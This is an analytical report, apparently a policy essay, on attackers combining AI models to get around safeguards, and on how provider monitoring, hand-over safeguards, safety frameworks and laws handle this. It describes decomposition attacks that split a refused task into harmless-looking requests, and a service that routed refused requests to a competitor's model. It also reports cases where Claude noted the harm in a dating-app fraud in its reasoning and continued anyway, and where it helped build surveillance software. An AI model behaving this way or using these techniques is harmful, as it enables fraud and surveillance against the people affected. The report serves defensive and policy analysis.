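In the first two cases, people combined models because each could do something different. On the dating apps, more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 users within two weeks. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, while a small model from another company suggested short replies for human workers who also posed as matches. Claude was doing the deceptive work itself, so the operators weren't using the other models to get around its refusals. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play and didn't reveal the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, though, Claude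 noted the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway.

The Mali case is the clearest example of a strong model making a lasting contribution to a system that then ran on other models. A single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform uses a local model to help write reports on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the finished platform. The benefit outlasted access to the strong model, as it did with the models Kaunismaa and colleagues trained, although here Claude provided software rather than training data.

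A stricter safeguard on Claude alone might have stopped this project or forced the consultant to use a weaker model for the engineering. Claude helped to build the surveillance system, and the system's purpose was fairly clear from the work, which included removing a warrant requirement. The safeguard would have been less useful against an operator who asked only for parts that looked harmless.

The developer of the virus researchers' service set it up to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Fable 5's own fallback has the opposite purpose, since it sends risky requests to a less able model rather than a more willing one. How much danger the service added depends on the ability of the competitor's model, which Anthropic doesn't describe.

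The service also combined models, with Claude editing documents for the same line of research that its classifiers had blocked. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant to cause harm. In May 2026, it banned the accounts it had linked to the service, but the operator was back within days.

In the bird flu case, safeguards seem to have worked much better. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mostly provided clerical help and limited support with planning, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. This supports the idea that switching to a weaker model reduces harm. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it could see only what the researcher did with Claude. The researcher might have used another company's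 model for the harder questions.

### Stolen access and false labels

Some attackers stole access to models. Symantec, another security company, reported in October 2026 on an agent that takes over exposed AI models. Such an agent becomes more capable only if the captured model is better than its own. Otherwise it gains computing power that someone else pays for, which may still be valuable.

Most of the thefts in Anthropic's report seem to have been meant to save money and hide the attacker's identity. One criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist also had sub-agents check findings from different AI models, which is a way of combining models, but to catch mistakes rather than to get around a refusal.

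A Russian-speaking criminal came closer to seeking help from a stronger model. This person stole keys for several providers' models from one AI company, then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. Every attempt failed. The case shows that at least one criminal thought a better model was worth considerable effort, but it doesn't show what that person would have achieved with it.

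Even an attacker's own records may list the wrong model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly relayed requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some people who thought they had switched away from Claude were still getting its answers. DeepSeek allegedly did this to selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. The groups CrowdStrike studied used both Claude Code and DeepSeek models, so this could have happened to them, but there is no evidence that it did. It couldn't have happened with models that people ran on their own computers, as the operator in Taiwan did.

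Buyers do not always get the model they paid for. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their passwords. ThreatDown (2026) found that most "criminal AI" on sale is a mainstream model with a jailbreak, a resold subscription, or a fraud that delivers nothing. Models that criminals trained themselves were extremely rare. Someone who buys a supposedly criminal model after a mainstream model refuses to help may therefore get the same model with a jailbreak.

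### Who ends up in these reports

Many of the best-documented attackers were careless. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers in Talos's study had accidentally exposed their logs online. All four groups in WIRED's story left their servers open, and the group behind the ARTEX campaign intermittently exposed its records. More careful attackers might combine models more skilfully, or they might avoid commercial models because providers keep records. We can't tell from the published cases which is more common.

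The sources of the evidence also affect which models appear in it. Talos collected logs from coding tools that mostly run commercial models, so it would have missed many people who used only local ones. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude and learns about other models mainly when someone mentions them or builds software that uses them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies attacks that Anthropic investigated over a year, so it leaves out attackers the company didn't notice. These reports probably undercount operations that split work among several providers, because each provider has only part of the evidence.

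Another bias makes safeguards look worse than they are. Someone who gives up after a refusal attacks nobody, so investigators have no incident to report. The people in these reports are mostly those who persisted or were never refused. The operator in Acronis's report also persisted, but with worse tools. We don't know how many others stopped at that point, and an estimate of how well refusals work would need to include them.

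Dangerous work was uncommon even in data that Anthropic chose because it looked suspicious. The company searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic describes the cases it published as the most notable and novel ones.

The publishers of these reports also stand to gain from them. Cisco, Acronis, CrowdStrike and ThreatDown sell security products, and alarming stories help to sell them. Anthropic benefits if readers believe that its strongest safeguards work and that its competitors' are weaker. Details that don't suit the publisher therefore deserve more weight. Acronis emphasises how often the attacker's agents failed, and calls such failures "severely underreported". Anthropic admits that Claude helped to build the service that got around its own refusals. These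 details are more convincing than forecasts such as CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within a year, which is reported in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026).

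## Monitoring by providers: what it can catch and what it cannot

The company that runs a strong model can usually check every request that reaches it, so it might notice a harmful project while the work is still under way. But if it judges each request alone, even a perfect classifier can't distinguish the pupil's take-home exam questions from ordinary use, because an adult brushing up on algebra might send exactly the same question and need the same answer. The company can't block the pupil's question without also turning away the adult. Stateful monitoring takes earlier requests into account, which can help tell the two apart.

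### Monitors that read the whole conversation

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much conversation history helps a monitor. They used 582 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split by earlier researchers into three to 13 harmless-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks in the same format. An open-weight Gemma model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the results of its actions. A monitor, also running on Gemma, followed each conversation and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

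A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks. A second monitor, which saw the whole conversation and judged what the requests added up to, caught 95.6%. The second monitor also had different instructions, which could have accounted for some of the improvement. A third monitor saw the whole conversation but, like the first, judged only the agent's latest action. It caught 94.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the earlier conversation.

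The monitors were much worse at timing. Ideally, the first alarm comes after the agent has committed to something harmful but before it has reached the harmful goal. The monitor with the 95.6% catch rate did this for only 16.6% of the harmful tasks, and the monitor with the best timing did it for 49.5%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, but it often responds to preparatory steps that an honest user might also take. Of 21 early alarms that the researchers examined, one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

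In some conversations, the agent refused as soon as the user asked for something harmful. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, even with instructions to judge only the agent's actions. These flags aren't wholly unreasonable, since the users had made harmful requests. But if people review every flag, they will spend much of their time on requests that the agent has already refused.

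A monitor can also be too specialised. When the malicious instruction came from a document or website instead of the user, the monitor that had done best on split tasks was hardly better than guessing (AUC 0.52), while the one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. Judging actions seems safer for agents that constantly read other people's text.

Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it. The conversations in their study also contained every part of the task. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, even a complete record of the strong model's conversations would lack the harmful part.

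### When a provider can't tell which requests belong together

A provider can use the history of requests only if it can connect them, for example by looking for similar requests across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that did this caught 65.8% of attacks in simulated traffic, while a monitor without the history caught 55%. Each wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. But similar requests may easily come from people who don't know each other.

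*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Bowen Sun and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, August 2026) examines how well any monitor could do in this situation. The researchers use the term "linkable group" for a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through a shared account. These groups may not match the people who use the answers. One person may have several accounts that seem unrelated, and one company account may serve a hundred employees who never share their work.

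Suppose three accounts each send one exam question. They might belong to three pupils practising separately, or to one pupil assembling the exam. If the requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, a monitor that knows nothing else has to treat both cases alike. The researchers prove this in general and show that analysing the model's answers wouldn't help, because the answers would be the same too.

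To test real monitors, the researchers built a benchmark of 91 cybersecurity programming tasks. Commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and an open-weight model with its refusals removed couldn't complete any of them alone. But the open-weight model could split each task into pieces that a protected model would answer, and the answers fitted together into a working program. The tasks required 365 different pieces, for which the researchers also produced 11,393 benign requests for the same functions in an innocent setting. They ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job.

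Attack success is the share of tasks for which the attacker gets every necessary piece, averaged over families of similar tasks. Benign denial is the share of matched benign requests that the monitor wrongly blocks. The researchers capped benign denial at 1% and allowed a monitor to block at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests.

They compared ten policies: no defence, eight practical monitors, and one privileged monitor that always knew which piece a request would supply. None of the ten both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limits. The best practical monitor within the limits judged each request together with a summary of earlier ones. It blocked 0.64% of the matched benign requests but reduced attack success only from 100% to 97.6%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the same monitor cut attack success to 2.5%, but only by blocking 65% of the matched benign requests.

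The researchers started with 491 candidate tasks and kept only the 262 that the weak model could complete with the protected model's help when there was no monitoring. An attack success of 100% therefore doesn't mean that splitting a task always works.

The practical monitors might have done better with better judges, since four of them relied on a language model with only two billion parameters. But even the privileged monitor, which recognised the pieces without error, had to block 22% of the matched benign requests to stop every attack. It lacked information about who would combine the answers. A monitor that also had this information could stop every attack without blocking any benign requests.

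The researchers also calculate the best possible result when accounts give no clue about which requests belong to an attack. To stop a task, a service has to withhold only one necessary piece, so it would choose the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of benign requests for the chosen pieces, added up over all the tasks, and B the number of benign requests that the service is willing to block. On the least protected task, attack success is then at least

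max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the benchmark, D is 1,998. A 1% limit allows about 114 wrongful blocks, so attack success on that task can't fall below about 94% (1 − 114/1,998). A service could do better on average by targeting only the tasks it can stop with the fewest wrongful blocks. It could stop a quarter of them by blocking 2.23% of the matched benign requests.

This calculation assumes that an attacker's requests look just like honest ones. The researchers built that assumption into their tests by giving the monitor the same text while varying which of several matching requests counted as part of the attack. Real attackers are often less careful, as seen in Talos's logs, and a monitor might catch many of them from their wording alone. The results therefore limit what a provider can promise about careful attackers, but they don't measure how often monitoring fails in practice.

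### When monitoring can work

Account history can sometimes help a provider distinguish attacks from honest use. If honest customers who need a certain kind of code request it repeatedly from the same accounts, while an attack comes from an account the service has never seen, the service can answer its regular customers and refuse that kind of code to newcomers. In the most favourable case the researchers tested, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matched benign requests. When the honest users were also newcomers, the same level of protection required blocking 17.5% of their requests.

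Even the favourable result holds only if each request gets a single attempt. If a second attempt were allowed, with the limit on wrongful blocks still at 1%, the attack success rate would be 37%.

The researchers therefore recommend measures that give the provider more information or limit what people can do with the answers. Reliable identity checks would help the provider link requests from the same person. Charging for new identities or limiting their use would make it harder to pose as many people. The provider could also control how people use its answers, for instance by running generated code in a closed environment instead of handing it over. This is similar to the permission rules for sub-agents, and it would work even if the provider didn't know who was asking. All these measures would make the service less convenient for honest users.

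### How many honest users a small error rate affects

Limits of 1% and 0.5% sound strict, but a popular service handles a huge number of requests. The share of honest requests that a monitor blocks is

s × d + (1 − s) × b,

where s is the share of honest requests that ask for something an attacker could also use, d is the share of those that the monitor blocks, and b is the share of all other honest requests that it blocks.

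Suppose a provider receives ten million honest requests a day, and 2% of them ask for something an attacker could use. At the limits of 1% for these requests and 0.5% for the rest, the monitor wrongly blocks 2,000 of the 200,000 requests an attacker could use and 49,000 of the other 9.8 million. That makes 51,000 wrongful blocks a day, or 0.51% of honest requests. If attackers send another 100 requests and the monitor blocks them all, only about one block in 500 is correct.

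Most wrongful blocks affect ordinary requests, because they are so numerous, but a specialist is wrongly blocked more often than an ordinary user. Someone who sends 30 ordinary requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once a week, while a researcher who sends 30 requests a day, all in a sensitive field, would be wrongly blocked every three or four days.

### Fable's hand-over to weaker models

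A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer, as when Fable hands flagged requests to a weaker model. The table shows how the rule has changed. The first column of rules is based on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, and the second on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Flagged request | Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Fable 5.2 |
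|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | No answer if the request tries to extract the model's reasoning |
| Building frontier language models | Fable answers, with hidden limits on its effectiveness | Opus 5 answers |

These classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. They apply by default in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who build products on Fable have to set up the hand-over themselves, and without it a blocked request stops. Anthropic also routes risky requests about offensive cybersecurity from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

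Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so the change gives biologists better substitute answers but may also reduce the protection. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology, and Opus 5 also has its own safeguards.

A broad classifier offers some protection against decomposition even if the provider doesn't know who is asking. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to the weaker model, so harmless-looking parts of a dangerous project went there too. This also wrongly blocked many harmless questions, such as homework. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. This figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the narrower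 classifier now misses.

Fable still hands over many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology. Legitimate research in these fields can be hard to distinguish from dangerous work. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

AI researchers had a different complaint, about a safeguard that was hidden from users. When Fable 5 detected work on frontier language models, it kept answering, but less effectively, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that secrecy probably makes a safeguard harder to get around. But honest users couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about, and safety researchers, whose work often resembles ordinary model development,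 couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them. Anthropic made the safeguard visible two days after the launch.

The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to check the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Some evaluators held back their private questions because Anthropic would have kept a copy.

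### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Anthropic keeps those copies for stateful monitoring. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes them automatically after 30 days, unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires otherwise. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged material, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Keeping the copies for 30 days reduces how much an attacker can hide by spreading work over several days, but if a project lasts longer than a month, its early copies may be deleted before it ends.

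Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't accept such storage because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's policy. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem found. OpenAI now lists the system in its developer documentation.

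Anthropic has since announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the plan, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage and have Anthropic's automated systems analyse them. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review the conversations.

This should work well if the customer is the victim, for instance if someone has stolen a bank's access key. It will probably work less well if the customer is misusing the model, since the customer would be investigating itself. OpenAI's system has an advantage here because OpenAI also receives a warning and can act on it. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect requests that one person has spread over several customers' accounts.

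Until the new arrangement is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible business customers to use Fable 5.2 without having their requests stored. The classifiers still check these requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't compare them with each other later. Individuals have no such option, as Anthropic was already storing their conversations before it introduced the 30-day rule. The privacy improvements have therefore mostly gone to organisations large enough to negotiate.

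### Identity checks and shared warnings

Anthropic also relaxes some safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus models, if safeguards keep blocking their defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology.

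Such programmes spare honest specialists some frustration. They also bring about the favourable situation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, where people with a legitimate need for sensitive help use accounts that the provider recognises. As more specialists join, fewer of the sensitive requests from unknown accounts will be honest, so blocking those requests will do less harm.

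Verifying a user's identity does not show how they will use the answers. A verified researcher could misuse their access, or someone could steal it, so the provider still has to monitor verified accounts. Identity checks are also likely to favour people with well-known employers over students and independent researchers, whose work may be equally legitimate.

Anthropic also charges customers for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development block before the model produces any output. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they have the fewest false alarms. Honest customers still pay when a classifier blocks their requests by mistake, and the charge may do little to deter a well-funded attacker.

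None of these measures lets one company see what a person does with another company's model. Companies could partly make up for this by sharing warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In a case like the covert service for virus researchers, Anthropic could alert the competitor whose model answered the requests that Claude would refuse.

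How much a warning to another provider helps depends on what it contains. A general description of a new kind of misuse raises few privacy concerns but won't identify anyone. Account or payment details might let the other provider recognise the same person, but a mistake could lock an innocent biologist out of several companies' models at once. Sharing the conversations would be more informative, but many business customers refuse to allow it, and under the new storage arrangements the companies' own staff may not have them. If the second model runs on the person's own computer, there is no other provider to warn.

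## What safety frameworks and laws assess: one model or the combination

A company can't see what people do with another company's model, but before releasing its own model it could test the two together. No major rule seems to require this, although some allow for it. The current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't require it, and neither do the EU's code of practice or California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't appear to require it either.

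### What the companies promise to test

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling the most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The framework commits the company to regular Risk Reports with test results "for each in-scope model", which means every model it has released and some that it uses internally. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group, but only to avoid repetition. The framework doesn't require Anthropic to test how its models work together or with other developers' models.

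Anthropic's stated aim is broader than the tests. Anthropic thinks that once a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the model's developer should show that using its products won't make people "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That standard would cover someone who gives Claude's harmless answers to an open-weight model. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

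Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm in a given scenario. Google accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the harm. This reasoning overlooks that a model lacking one necessary capability can still contribute a great deal if another model supplies it. Google also tries to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which could include systems with several models, but the framework doesn't mention multi-model systems. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a single model, one type of risk at a time.

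OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026, when the company placed Astra at the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that a new version was in preparation. The framework covers significant agent systems as well as models. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best surrounding software available. When deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also reviews other companies' models, but only those that have crossed a threshold themselves. The weak models in Jones and colleagues' experiments would have been far too weak to be included in that review.

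Testing a model without its refusals also covers many combinations with weaker models. If the tested model can't do a harmful task even with the best software, adding a weaker model will rarely help, because a weaker model mainly helps by complying with requests that the stronger one would refuse, and the tested version already complies. Exceptions include a small model with a specialised skill, or hundreds of agents that share discoveries, as in the Hugging Face incident.

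The more serious gap appears after a model crosses a threshold. Its developer then relies on safeguards, and usually tests them by trying to get harmful answers out of the model. Safeguards can pass these tests and still not stop someone whose harmful plan needs only harmless answers from the model. Models below the thresholds also leave a gap, because their developers may release them with few safeguards, even if a new open-weight model lets people do more with the answers that other companies' models already give.

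### What the laws require

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks like these served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This may explain why the laws also focus on single models.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law lets them choose the tests.

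Its definition of catastrophic risk does cover some combinations. It includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which implies that the harm counts if it did. But the incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a strong model answers ordinary programming questions and a small open-weight model uses the answers in an attack. It's doubtful that this risk counts, because the strong model didn't carry out the attack and the small one may not be a frontier model under the law.

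The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to addressing combinations. Its safety chapter lists sources of risk that developers should consider, including a model's access to other AI models and its interactions with them. Under the chapter, tests should also reflect the tools and software that people are likely to use with the model. A developer could probably satisfy the chapter with a written argument, without testing a pair of models. But regulators could reasonably ask why the developer had ignored a combination that researchers had already shown to work.

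OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It applies to "covered models", and OpenAI decides for each model whether to accept the remaining risk.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could make companies keep their promises, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will look for tests of models in combination only if the company promised them.

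Proposals for further laws also focus on single models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts risk assessments of commercially released models first among its five principles for legislation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". It also depends on what other developers have released.

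### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Let V(M) be the harm that people could do with the set of models M that is already available. The marginal risk of releasing a new model m is then

V(M ∪ {m}) − V(M).

A test of the new model alone measures only V({m}), which can be too high or too low.

It is too high if the new model duplicates what other models offer. For example, on Brown and colleagues' biology questions, GPT-5 added nothing for someone who already had Qwen3-235B.

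Testing a model alone underestimates its marginal risk if it complements other models. On Jones and colleagues' flawed-code task, Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone, Llama 2 70B scored at most 3.3%, and the pair scored 42.7%. Access to Opus therefore added 39.4 percentage points for someone who already had Llama, although a test of Opus alone would have found no danger. Llama added the full 42.7 points for someone who already had Opus. Whichever model is released second seems responsible for nearly all the harm, so marginal risk is a poor way to assign blame.

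The companies' frameworks mostly deal with duplication, where other developers' models already pose similar risks. Google reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what others already pose, plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even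 if its marginal risk is small.

These conditions make it harder for each company to use the others as an excuse. But none of the three frameworks explicitly calls for assessing whether another company's weaker model makes a release more dangerous.

Some rules avoid comparisons with current models. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its novel-weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 exempts information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from loosening as models improve, but it doesn't show what someone could achieve by combining the new model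 with other current models.

### When someone else releases a model

The set M changes whenever anyone publishes a model, so an assessment can go out of date even if the model it covers stays the same. For example, a better open-weight attacker makes an unchanged target easier to jailbreak, according to Panfilov and colleagues' curve.

Most triggers for a new assessment concern the developer's own models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and between reports it must do an extra analysis only when one of its own models is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. Google considers a new assessment when a later version of its model is materially better. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but new models are released more often than that.

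OpenAI has a more promising rule. For each covered model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning may no longer hold. The release of a much stronger open-weight model would be an obvious condition to include. OpenAI gives no examples of these conditions, so readers can't tell whether it includes this one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

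The set of available models can change quickly. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

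The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). Most of the skill probably came from general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had strong reasons to keep.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the weights became public on 4 November, so users can now train away the model's refusals. Removing material from the training data should last longer than refusal training, because users can't draw out knowledge that the model never acquired. But they might get some of it elsewhere, including from another model. Moonshot's two scores don't measure how much of the missing knowledge that would supply.

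This weakens the assumption that unrestricted models are too weak to be dangerous. A model that scores 81% on a hacking test needs much less help than Jones and colleagues' weak models or the local models the operator in Taiwan used.

One test can't show that the assumption is now false. Kimi scored 90.5%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, so Kimi could still be far behind Astra against well-protected systems. The score also doesn't show that Kimi meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which can involve automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

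A better open-weight model may make other companies' safeguards less useful on some tasks and more useful on others. On tasks the open-weight model can do alone, strict safeguards on a stronger model accomplish little, as with Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. On tasks slightly beyond its ability, it may be better able than earlier models to use the stronger model's harmless answers, so safeguards that limit those answers could matter more. Which effect is larger will depend on the task, and assessing either model alone can't show which it is.

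### Whether testing combinations is practical

Testing every pair of models isn't sensible, even though Spera proved that two safe agents can be unsafe together. If 99 other models were on the market, the developer of a new one would have 99 pairs and 4,851 groups of three to test. Each combination would have to be tested on several tasks, with the work divided in several ways, and experts would have to check many of the results. The tests would also leave out competitors' unreleased models, and the list of models would change every week.

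Assessing one model at a time also makes responsibility clear. A developer can retrain its own model, add a classifier or delay a release, but it can't fix another developer's model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, the services that run models, the businesses that offer them and their users "to secure the systems they control". This division is reasonable, but it leaves the combination unsecured when a criminal copies answers from one company's model into another's, because only the criminal controls the whole combination.

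These are good reasons to keep testing models one at a time, but they don't rule out testing a few representative pairs as well. Kaunismaa and colleagues used four open-weight models, and Brown and colleagues compared seven strong models using mainly a single small model. A developer could similarly test its own model, with all safeguards on, alongside the two or three best open-weight models, and measure how much its model's harmless answers improve their results. The test would need the same baselines as the published experiments.

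Testing even a few pairs could inform specific decisions. For example, when a company narrows a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, it could use an open-weight model to test whether the newly permitted answers help with anything dangerous. It could repeat the test whenever a clearly better open-weight model appears, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend for jailbreaks.

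Finding no dangerous combination would be weaker evidence than finding one. The best partner isn't always the strongest model, as the results for Mistral 7B on flawed code showed, so a developer that tested only the top few models could miss a more dangerous combination. If the developer did find one, there might be no way to fix the problem without affecting honest users.

Public testing bodies are probably better placed than competitors to do some of this work, because several companies could give them confidential access to unreleased models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals would both allow for this. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, and OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. The testing bodies would need permission to test one company's model together with another's, and the authority to reopen an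 assessment when a third company publishes something new.
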